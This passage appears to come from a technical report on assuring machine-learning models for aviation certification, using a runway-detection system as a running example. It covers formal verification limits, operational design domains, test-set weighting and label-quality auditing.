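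| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness around sample images | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness around sample images | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness around sample images | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

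The overall figure of 94% can mislead because almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. A problem also counts as solved when a tool refutes the claim. On the traffic-sign problems, the winner solved 80%, but no tool proved any network robust around even one image.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 claims about VGG16 but only 123 of 200 about vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the region X, which in some of the VGG16 problems allows only one pixel to change. Several benchmarks also exclude images that simple methods could already verify, so the shares of claims proved do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images.

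Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen supplied six such image classifiers for the competition. One, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 84% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove it both correct and robust on 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems across the six networks.

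Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. A late bug spoiled one tool's counterexamples, and even the winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, far more than any other tool. The proofs may be correct, but the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs.

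Rounding can also cause errors. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. An applicant would therefore have to show that a proof about the trained model also holds for the inference model on the aircraft. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, which would reduce the need to trust the verifier.

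### Nobody can specify a runway in pixels

The second obstacle is defining what to prove, and faster computers and better algorithms would not remove it. To prove that the runway system works throughout its ODD, the applicant would have to define X as the set of all images a camera could take under the approved conditions. Each image consists of 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 pixels in three colours). The ODD limits four physical parameters, but no known formula converts these limits into limits on the pixels. The correct output is just as hard to define, because it depends on where the runway is in the image, which is what the network is supposed to find.

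The applications studied by the MLEAP Consortium differ in the same way. Complete agreement with the ACAS Xu table is defined for each input separately, but 95% accuracy in finding aircraft damage only makes sense for a stated distribution of photographs.

One way around the obstacle is to put an image generator in front of the network. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Engineers can state ranges for these, and several tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it learned from photographs of dry taxiways, the proofs may not apply to wet ones. The applicant still needs statistical evidence of how well the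 generator matches the real world. The benchmark also tests only a modest property, that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model.

A few properties of the runway system can be specified without describing runways. For instance, the left corners in the output should always lie to the left of the right corners. Here X could be every possible image, so the specification is trivial, but the proof is hard to compute. A few lines of conventional code that reject impossible outputs would probably be better than a proof.

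### Robustness around sample images

Without a general specification, researchers mostly prove local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The input set X is then a small box around one sample. The runway system outputs positions instead of labels, so the claim might be that all four predicted corners stay within five pixels of their marked positions when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

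Such proofs are useful against sensor noise and deliberate small changes to the image, and they could contribute to the evidence of stability that EASA requests for the trained model. But the boxes are very small compared with the variation in an ODD. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, with example limits of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 images per second moves 2 metres between images, which is 200,000 times the 0.01-millimetre limit, so a proof around one image would not cover the next.

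Katz and colleagues also define global robustness, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs and so needs no samples. Verifying it requires analysing two copies of the network at once over the whole input space, and in 2017 they managed this only for small networks. A globally robust network could still be consistently wrong, because the property concerns how the output changes, not whether it is correct.

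A set of local proofs therefore depends on the samples at the centres of the boxes. In the earlier example, a verifier might prove robustness for 95%, 90%, 80% and 40% of the images in the four combinations of visibility and sun elevation, from the most common to the rarest. The overall share would then be about 93% on set B, which follows the target distribution, and about 76% on set A, which has equal numbers of each combination. The network and the verifier are the same and every proof is valid, so the difference comes only from the mix of images.

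The 93% is estimated from a sample, so it needs a confidence bound, just as a failure rate does. If all the images come from two airports, the proofs give no information about a third airport. If an image is labeled with the wrong position, the applicant will have proved only that the network's output stays close to that wrong position.

### What to prove and what to leave to statistics

A proof is worth attempting when engineers can state both X and Y without referring to examples, and when the network is small enough or has few enough inputs for current tools. To use the least computation, engineers can search for counterexamples first, then compute bounds without splitting, and run a complete verifier only on the cases still undecided. A timeout is not evidence of safety, so the applicant should report timeouts along with the proofs.

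Claims to try to prove:

- A network with a few physical inputs obeys stated rules over whole ranges, as in ACAS Xu.
- An output stays within fixed limits, or moves in the required direction when an input rises. The benchmark on aircraft components includes both kinds of claim.
- A small network stays close to a trusted table or formula over a stated region.
- The output is stable around particular images that matter to the safety assessment, such as those from a known incident.

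Claims to leave to statistics:

- The network finds the runway in images from across the ODD.
- The failure rate under the target distribution is below a stated limit.
- The network is locally robust on a stated share of operational images. Each proof settles one image, but the share is a statistical estimate.
- An image generator produces images that are close enough to real ones for proofs about it to be relevant.
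- The system also works at airports, or in kinds of weather, that nobody can describe as a set of pixel values.

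## Describing the input space and the distribution expected in use

A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of its inputs, so the applicant has to describe the conditions in which the model will operate and how often each will occur before test results can count as evidence. Engineers can derive most of the conditions from the system's intended use. The frequencies are harder to establish because they depend on where and when customers will fly.

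### From the concept of operations to a parameter list

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept of operations, a plain-language description of who will use the system, for which tasks and how. The description includes step-by-step scenarios, some of them outside the conditions the system is designed for. For the runway system, one scenario might be a clear daytime approach, and another an approach during which haze thickens until the pilot has to ignore the display.

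Engineers next describe the operational domain, the operating conditions for the system as a whole. They sort these conditions into scenery (fixed things such as runways), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft and other traffic), and mark each one as included or excluded. They assume that any condition not listed has no effect on the system, and the applicant has to validate this assumption. Engineers then break the system down into functions, identify the ones that a learned model will perform, and define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for each model.

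The ODD has to describe conditions in terms of the model's inputs. Werner and colleagues demonstrate this on a collision avoidance system with separate networks for vertical and horizontal advice. The vertical network takes as input the difference in height between two aircraft, not their altitudes. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the network's predictions extend up to 60 seconds ahead, this parameter ranges from -10,000 to 10,000 feet.

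Engineers look for parameters they have overlooked by studying the sensors, searching standards and existing data sets, and drawing a diagram of the objects in a typical situation with their attributes. In the collision avoidance example, the researchers used the diagram to add the pilot's reaction time, which they then set to zero, as earlier studies had. Subject-matter experts review the finished list. By comparison, the MLEAP Consortium's ODD for ACAS Xu has only six parameters. It doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so data on helicopters would fit it as well as data on aeroplanes.

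The range of each parameter also needs to be checked. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off function that covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and speeds up to Mach 0.4. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at sea level and the system has to handle lower take-offs in another way. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the applicant must either exclude them or raise the limit. A stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but this case cannot occur because no runway is that high.

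Dependencies exclude such impossible combinations. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the tables they use cannot express dependencies. The tables show only each parameter's full range, so the applicant for the runway system would have to state the rule linking distance to visibility separately.

The researchers' tables have a column for parameter distributions. In the ODD of the vertical network, seven of the 16 parameters are constants, and they leave the column blank for the other nine because the distributions "depend on the collected data". The target distribution for checking those data needs an independent source, because any data set matches a distribution computed from itself.

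### Deriving the region from recorded data

Experts may not know how the parameters of a complex system limit each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the region from recorded states instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Set some records aside for calibration, and merge the remaining records that lie closer together than the recording system can resolve.
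2. Place a bell-shaped function around each remaining point, with the value 1 at the point and lower values further away. The functions are wider where points lie close together.
3. Combine the values at any new point x into one score, 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of the individual functions at x. Two values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. If the score is too high at a point known to lie outside the ODD, shrink the function that contributes most, and repeat as necessary.
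5. Use the records set aside to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar states, such as 10%. Points that reach the threshold count as inside.

The researchers tested this method on collision avoidance data with a known ODD, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded states left large parts of both ODDs uncovered.

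The method handles gaps in the data better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the hull still accepted 55% of the points there, while the new method accepted 4%. When they added the region's points as examples known to lie outside, its acceptance rate fell to about 0.6%.

Christensen and colleagues point out that the result reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The region would include a dangerous condition that pilots often fly in and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. The method also gives no target distribution. Because of the merging in the first step, a state that aircraft visited a thousand times affects the region no more than one they visited once.

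### Why the proportions matter

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the effect of class proportions using a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. The classifier correctly labels 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
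|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

If the customer requires 90% accuracy in Germany, the second tester would reject the classifier even though it passes. Both testers counted correctly, but each measured accuracy for a population that does not exist.

Both testers can correct this by reweighting, which gives each picture a weight equal to its class's share of the target distribution divided by that class's share of the test set. For the first tester, each dog has a weight of 42.9/10 = 4.29 and each cat a weight of 57.1/90 = 0.635. The classifier was right on 85 dogs and 855 cats, so the weighted number correct is 85 × 4.29 + 855 × 0.635, or about 907 out of 1,000. The 765 dogs and 95 cats classified correctly for the second tester, with weights of 0.476 and 5.71, give the same 90.7%.

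Reweighting makes the result less precise. The first tester's figure depends heavily on 100 pictures of dogs, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. About 325 pictures in those proportions would have given the same precision. Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers must recalculate the statistical significance after reweighting.

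Weighting cannot make up for a class with no pictures. It also works only if the pictures within each class are typical of that class. If all 900 cats were photographed in daylight, the result would give little evidence about cats at night. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes further until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. In practice, the applicant has to stop dividing when labels or images run out.

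### Sources for the target distribution

For a household pet, national statistics supply the proportions. For an ODD parameter, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose an order of preference, in which engineers use the first source available:

1. representative data from real operation
2. data from a representative reference simulation
3. a physically motivated assumption, for example that a parameter is uniformly or normally distributed
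4. expert knowledge or existing standards in the field

If none of these exists, the engineers flag the parameter as undefined and investigate further. In every case, they document the source and the reasoning so that an assessor can trace the target to its origin.

The runway system would probably need several of these sources. The times and places of past flights determine the sun angle exactly. A physical argument may be enough for distance. If the camera records at a fixed rate and the aircraft flies at a constant speed, every kilometre of the approach yields the same number of images, so distance is uniformly distributed. Stefani and colleagues use the same reasoning for the time remaining until two aircraft are closest. The airports' weather records are the obvious source for visibility, but they cover every hour of the year, while pilots of small aircraft fly mostly by day and avoid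 bad weather. The applicant would have to select the hours in which approaches took place.

The order ranks sources by kind, not quality, so a few hundred flights from one flying club might be a worse guide than a good simulation. If 10 of 200 recorded approaches had reduced visibility, the estimate would be 5%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, even if the approaches were independent and typical. Each target should therefore have a stated uncertainty range, along with a calculation of how much the failure rate changes across that range.

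In their case study, the DLR researchers had 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each of two collision avoidance networks. The original experiments were not meant to be representative, so the researchers took the target distributions from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, which are further down the list. For the difference in height, they assumed a normal distribution across the full range of 2,800 feet in either direction. Most of the data lay within 500 feet, and the parameter failed one of their two measures of agreement. They attribute the failure partly to the assumed target, because realistic encounters cluster near small differences. An applicant who added encounters at large height differences to match the target would have made the data less realistic.

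### When every parameter is right and the combination is wrong

The DLR procedure gives a separate target for each parameter, called a marginal distribution. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of parameter values. Many different joint distributions can have the same marginals.

In the earlier example, 5% of approaches had reduced visibility and 21% had a low sun, and the two conditions were almost independent. But haze may be more common in the early morning and evening, when the sun is low. The second target below keeps both marginals and changes only how often the conditions occur together.

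| Conditions | Nearly independent | Haze mostly with low sun | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good visibility, high sun | 75% | 78% | 1% |
| Good visibility, low sun | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| Reduced visibility, high sun | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Reduced visibility, low sun | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| All | 1.55% fail | 1.97% fail | |

Checking each parameter separately cannot distinguish the two targets, even though the most dangerous combination is four times as common in the second. With these marginals, that combination's share can be anything from 0% to 5%, and the overall failure rate correspondingly ranges from 1.41% to 2.11%. If the maximum allowed failure rate were 2.5%, the system would pass under any joint distribution with these marginals, so the applicant could stop there. If it were 1.8%, the applicant would need to know how haze and sun angle are related.

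Checking pairs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that long distance, haze and a low sun each occur on half of all approaches, and that every approach has either none of them or exactly two, with all four possibilities equally common. Each pair then occurs together on a quarter of approaches, as it would if the conditions were independent, but all three never occur together.

### Ways to specify a joint distribution

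Dividing each of the runway system's parameters into five bins gives 625 combinations. Few applicants could directly estimate a probability for each combination, so they need a more compact description of the distribution.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each parameter to the ones that depend on it. Suppose visibility depends on the sun angle, distance depends on visibility, and the lateral angle depends on nothing else. The joint distribution is then a product:

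P(sun, lateral, visibility, distance) = P(sun) × P(lateral) × P(visibility | sun) × P(distance | visibility)

The vertical bar means "given". The four tables contain 5 + 5 + 25 + 25 = 60 probabilities instead of 625. This reduction assumes that the sun angle affects distance only through visibility, and the applicant has to defend that assumption. Larger networks are also laborious to maintain, because changing one parameter's bins affects the conditional tables of its neighbours.

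Copulas separate the dependence between parameters from their marginal distributions. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions of two parameters, their joint cumulative distribution can always be written as C(F₁(x), F₂(y)), where the copula C fully describes how they depend on each other. To sample from the common Gaussian copula, engineers draw two correlated normal variables, convert each to its percentile, and look up the value at that percentile in each parameter's own distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 between visibility and sun elevation, reduced visibility and a low sun would coincide on about 3% of approaches, compared with about 1% if they were independent. The choice of copula matters most for rare extremes. Unless the correlation is perfect, a Gaussian copula makes two variables almost independent far enough into their tails, so it can understate how often two extreme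 conditions coincide.

Wiesbrock proposes a third approach, the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), and demonstrates it on automatic trains. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties, and the classes into which each property falls. A PEON adds a probability for every combination of classes. Engineers supply only the marginal probabilities, for example from weather tables, and the dependencies, stated as rules or simple functions. Algorithms then use this information to construct a complete Bayesian network, from which testers can draw random test cases.

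Some rules make the joint distribution easy to work out from the marginals. One rule in the railway model is that it does not snow in warm weather. Suppose 30% of days are cold, 70% are warm, and it snows on 5% of days. All the snow must fall on cold days, so 5% of days are cold with snow, 25% are cold without snow, 70% are warm without snow, and none are warm with snow. Treating temperature and snow as independent would make 3.5% of days both warm and snowy. If the marginal figure for snow were 40%, no joint distribution could satisfy the rule, and the engineers would know that one of their figures was wrong.

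A looser dependency, such as "the higher the sun, the better the visibility", requires optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. The algorithm searches for the joint distribution that keeps both marginals and stays as close as possible to the stated relationship. The table below uses invented figures and minimises the squared number of steps between the sun-height class and the visibility class.

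| | Reduced visibility | Moderate visibility | Good visibility | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Medium sun | 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| High sun | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |

This is too strict, since clear evenings do occur. Wiesbrock therefore adds a noise setting that spreads probability to neighbouring combinations and then rescales the table until it matches the marginals again. At full noise the parameters become independent, and 12% of approaches would have a low sun with good visibility. The setting can produce any figure from 0% to 12%, and the marginals do not determine which one is correct. The solution also depends on squaring the number of steps. With the plain number of steps, a table with 10% in that cell would be just as good a solution as the one above.

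A PEON makes such choices visible, and engineers can estimate the noise from data if they have records of both parameters together. Without these records, the output is a guess, even if it looks precise, and the applicant should report the failure rate for several settings. There is little published evidence for the method so far. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than test sets chosen to cover combinations. A research project also used a rudimentary PEON to generate test cases for a railway object detector. A detailed comparison with conventional methods is still to come.

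### Matching use, sampling evenly or oversampling danger

After defining the distribution expected in operation, the applicant still has to decide whether each data set should follow it. An even spread over the ODD is an alternative, but it isn't neutral because it depends on how the engineers measure the parameters. If visibility is uniformly distributed between 5 and 50 kilometres, 11% of images have visibility below 10 kilometres. If haze density, which is inversely proportional to visibility, is uniformly distributed over the same conditions, 56% do.

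There is a good case for oversampling rare and dangerous conditions in the training data. Training algorithms usually minimise the average error over the training images, so a combination of conditions that makes up 1% of the images has little influence on the result unless the model does very badly on it. Werner and colleagues expect developers to add simulated data for critical situations that are too rare or too hazardous to record. Wiesbrock wants training data to follow the proportions of use, because imbalance can distort what the model learns. For example, a weather classifier may report haze too often if half of its training images show haze. This risk seems smaller for a model that locates runways, and developers can check for it with validation data that follow the target distribution. Developers who oversample should document a separate target distribution for the training set,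 so that an assessor can tell whether the imbalance is deliberate or the result of careless data collection.

Reweighting gives the applicant some freedom over the proportions used in testing. The table compares three test sets of 1,000 independent images for the runway system, using the nearly independent target. It lists the images from the most common combination to the rarest.

| Test set | Images per combination | Failures before weighting | Standard error of overall rate after weighting | Standard error for the rarest combination |
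|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches use | 750, 200, 40, 10 | 1.55% | 0.39 points | 13 points |
| Equal numbers | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 7% | 0.51 points | 2.5 points |
| Moderate oversampling | 650, 240, 75, 35 | 2.2% | 0.36 points | 6.8 points |

Moderate oversampling gives a slightly better overall estimate than sampling in proportion to use, and a much better one for the rarest combination. The number of images taken from each combination is proportional to its share of use multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its expected failure rate, so combinations with less predictable results are sampled more heavily relative to their use. The applicant needs a rough estimate of p beforehand, which the validation data can provide. Taking equal numbers of images from each combination is better if the main purpose is to find weak spots.

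A data set that matches the distribution expected in use is simpler to evaluate, because the raw result needs no weights. The result also remains valid for properties that nobody recorded, provided the applicant drew the images at random from actual operation. In an oversampled set, the weights correct only for the listed parameters.

A limit on the overall failure rate may not be enough. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. If it misses people with light skin at a hundredth of that rate and people with dark skin at twice that rate, and the groups are equally large, the average just about meets the limit, but the limit should hold for each group. The applicant then has to draw test cases for each group separately, with all other conditions in the proportions that apply to that group. Each group needs enough cases to support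 its own bound on the failure rate. The same applies to any condition for which the safety assessment sets its own limit, such as approaches in haze.

### What the parameter list leaves out

Every distribution described so far covers only the parameters that someone thought of. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model that receives altitude and Mach number during take-off. Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound, which rises with air temperature, so an aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If all the training data came from cooler conditions and temperature is not a parameter, the inputs on a hot day look ordinary and the model can respond wrongly. The researchers call such inputs "novelty" data and note that monitoring in operation may not detect them, because engineers would already have included as a parameter any condition they knew how to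 detect. Engineers have a better chance of finding them by investigating unexplained failures in tests and in service, and by collecting data in varied places and seasons.

Images add a different difficulty because they show many conditions that are missing from the records. Aircraft instruments do not record worn runway markings, for example, or glare on wet tarmac. Werner and colleagues note that a model may capture the weather in an image only indirectly, but that the weather still belongs in the ODD and in the collected data. Someone therefore has to label such conditions. The applicant can limit this work by labelling a random sample and using broad classes, such as "wet" and "dry", although these overlook differences within each class.

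Open text has no usable list of parameters. For example, if a maintenance assistant answers typed questions from mechanics, engineers could record the language, length and topic of each question, but two questions that match on all three may need opposite answers because one contains the word "not". Engineers therefore cannot define classes with a uniform failure rate or list the combinations that a complete data set would have to contain. The applicant can still estimate the failure rate on a random sample of questions that mechanics asked. This gives evidence of representativeness for the period of the sample, but not of completeness, and it may soon be out of date if mechanics change their questions as they learn what the assistant can do.

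## Checking records, labels and the separation of data sets

The applicant needs to check the records, the labels and the split between training and test data before comparing the data with a target distribution, because a match means little if the recorded values are wrong. The table lists the main checks for the runway system, and ISO/IEC 5259 includes measures for several of them.

| Check | Statistic | Usual fault | How it shows |
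|---|---|---|---|
| Valid range | Share of values outside the possible range | Typing errors, or codes such as -999 for "no reading" | Impossible values, such as a negative distance |
| Units | Ratio of the recorded value to an independently computed one | Radians in a column of degrees, feet in a column of metres | Many records with the same wrong ratio |
| Sensor faults | Longest run of identical readings | A frozen or saturated sensor | Constant height during a descent, or readings piled up at the sensor's limit |
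| Missing values | Share of blanks under each set of conditions | Sensors that fail in bad weather | More blanks in haze than in clear air |
| Provenance | Share of files with a known camera, flight and processing history | Files from different sources with different processing | Checksums that do not match, or a file property that predicts the label |
| Duplicates | Share of test images with a near-copy in the training data | The same flight delivered twice | Pairs of almost identical images |
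| Label accuracy | Error rate in a random sample | Corners marked on a taxiway | An expert's marks differ from the label |
| Agreement between annotators | Kappa, or the distance between two people's marks | Unclear instructions | Disagreements concentrated on a few kinds of image |

### Wrong values that look normal

A range check finds only impossible values, so it would miss the earlier example of sun angles recorded in radians. An elevation in radians never exceeds 1.6, which is a plausible value in degrees for a sun just above the horizon. Engineers can catch this error by recomputing the elevation in degrees from the time and position of each image. The recorded value divided by the computed one should be 1, but it is about 0.017 if the record is in radians.

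Codes cause similar trouble. In many countries, airport weather reports give visibility as four digits in metres, and 9999 means "10 kilometres or more". Software that reads the code as a number puts most clear approaches at 9,999 metres, just inside the "reduced visibility" class of the earlier examples. A histogram would show a spike at that value. Even when read correctly, the code doesn't distinguish 15 kilometres from 50, so the applicant needs another source for visibilities above 10 kilometres.

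The easiest way to find sensor faults is to compare instruments with each other. At the speed and image rate used earlier, the recorded distance to the runway should fall by about 2 metres per image. A long run of identical distances suggests a frozen sensor, and a sudden jump suggests lost images or a clock error. An odd value, such as a sun elevation of 70 degrees, may also be correct but outside the ODD. In that case, the record should be removed from the test set with its values unchanged and the reason noted.

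Provenance matters partly because differences in how data were processed can reveal the correct label. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier of bird calls whose recordings for each species come from sources with different audio formats. The model could learn to recognise the format instead of the bird. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a real case in a data set used to test document classifiers, which contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Identification codes appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier that received only features of these codes chose the correct category out of 16 for 69% of the pages it was tested on, and a leading model lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed the codes.

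The runway system could have a similar flaw if a supplier cropped its images around the runway. The applicant can test for this by scoring a model that outputs the average corner positions for every image.

### Data that are missing for a reason

Sensors often fail under the same conditions that make the model fail. Suppose 500 of 10,000 approaches have reduced visibility, and the visibility sensor fails on 40% of these but on only 2% of the others. Then 200 + 190 = 390 records have no visibility value, which is less than 4% of the total. If the applicant deletes them, reduced visibility makes up 300 of the remaining 9,610 approaches, or 3.1% instead of 5%. With the model's failure rates from the earlier table (8% on average in reduced visibility and 1.2% otherwise), its measured failure rate drops from 1.55% to 1.42%. Filling the blanks with the average visibility would put all 390 approaches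 in the "good" class and lower the share of reduced visibility to 3.0%.

The applicant's options depend on why the values are missing. If the blanks are unrelated to the conditions ("missing completely at random"), deleting the incomplete records only makes the sample smaller. If the blanks depend only on something in the records, such as an old sensor at one airport ("missing at random"), the applicant can give that airport's complete records more weight. In the example, the blanks depend on the visibility itself ("missing not at random"), and no calculation on the remaining readings can recover the true share.

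The applicant then needs another source, such as a nearby weather station, or a range that allows for the worst case. The share of approaches with reduced visibility would be 3.0% if none of the 390 approaches had it and 6.9% if all of them did. The overall failure rate would lie between 1.41% and 1.68%, provided the model's failure rate in each class is the same with and without a working sensor.

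Some approaches leave no record, for instance because the pilot turned back in thick haze or the camera had misted over. Counting blanks does not reveal these approaches, so the applicant should compare the image archive with the flight logs.

### How many labels to check

Suppose an expert re-marks the runway corners in 300 randomly chosen test images and finds no wrong labels. If the label error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. This probability falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, so a limit of 0.1% requires almost 3,000 labels without an error. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and correcting that label does not lower it again.

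The calculation assumes that the expert recognises every wrong label. If the expert catches only 80% of them, the check supports a limit of about 1.2%. The calculation also gives one figure for the whole data set, although labels may be much worse in some parts. Larson and Leach estimate that about 10.5% of the labels in their collection are wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. For the runway system, the expert should check every image with both haze and a low sun, because a random sample would contain very few of them.

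The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance or use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. Otherwise, checking labels until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high. Confidence sequences can require many checks, however. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of species labels on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. An existing confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

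Their own method needed 603. It groups the records by label and by camera station, because errors cluster at particular stations. It predicts each group's error rate from the checks so far, samples more heavily from large groups with uncertain results, and weights each finding to correct for the uneven sampling. Poor predictions make the audit longer but not invalid. Runway images could be grouped by annotator, airport or camera instead of by station.

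### Why 1% label error rules out a 0.1% claim

Suppose the runway model has a true failure rate of 0.05% and the applicant wants to demonstrate a rate below 0.1%. The test set has 20,000 independent images, and 1% of the labels are wrong. The model fails on about 10 images. On another 200 it finds the runway correctly, but the labels are in the wrong place, so the test counts these as failures too. The measured failure rate is about 210 in 20,000, or 1.05%. Even a perfect model would have a measured failure rate of 1%, and a larger test set would only measure that 1% more precisely.

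Subtracting the label error rate is impractical because the applicant would have to know it very accurately. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes some 150,000 expert checks.

Adjudication takes much less work. Experts decide for each of the 210 counted failures whether the model or the label was wrong. They should not know which position came from the model and which from the label. If they remove the 200 false failures, the 10 real ones give an upper confidence bound of about 0.085%, which is below the limit.

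However, adjudicating only the failures can only improve the model's score. A wrong label can also hide a failure if the model makes the same mistake as the annotators. Some runways have a displaced threshold, a landing point some way beyond the start of the pavement. If the annotators always marked the start of the pavement instead, a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same, and the test would count its wrong outputs as correct.

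Models reproduce many wrong labels in published benchmarks. The best reported accuracy on the tobacco documents is 98.8%, although about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, the model must agree with the wrong label on at least 9% of the test documents. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did.

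In the runway example, three hidden failures among the 19,790 apparent successes would raise the upper bound above 0.1%. A random check of 300 successes would have about a 96% chance of missing all three. The applicant should therefore have a second person mark every test image and send the disagreements to an expert.

### What agreement between annotators shows

Two people who mark the same corner rarely choose the same pixel. If their errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference between their marks is √2 times that of one person's error. A typical difference of 1.4 pixels in each direction therefore implies a typical error of about 1 pixel per person, which is a fifth of a five-pixel tolerance.

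For categories, the raw share of agreement can mislead. Suppose two people sort 1,000 images into wet and dry runways, each calls 50 of them wet, and they agree on 930. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

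This is low, since 1 would be perfect agreement. The two people agreed on only 15 of the 85 images that either of them called wet. The instructions probably need a clearer definition of "wet".

High agreement does not prove that labels are right, because two annotators can share a misunderstanding. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues point out that majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones. They had to revise their instructions repeatedly as annotators met unforeseen cases. Showing annotators a suggested answer also biases them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues report that suggesting a class for kitchen objects raised the proportion of annotators who chose it by 16.8 percentage points. The second person to mark a runway should therefore not see the first person's marks or the model's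 output.

### Label errors in benchmarks and the tools that look for them

Label error rates above 1% are common. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated that entire validation set and estimated about 12%. The estimates differ partly because Northcutt and colleagues checked only labels that an algorithm had flagged. They also depend on what counts as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two complete relabellings of the ImageNet images and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

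The 2021 study used confident learning, an algorithm that flags an image when a model not trained on it gives another class a much higher probability than the given label. On average, human reviewers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, but for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 they confirmed only 54 of 275. One wrongly flagged image showed a runway seen from inside a cockpit and was correctly labelled as an aeroplane.

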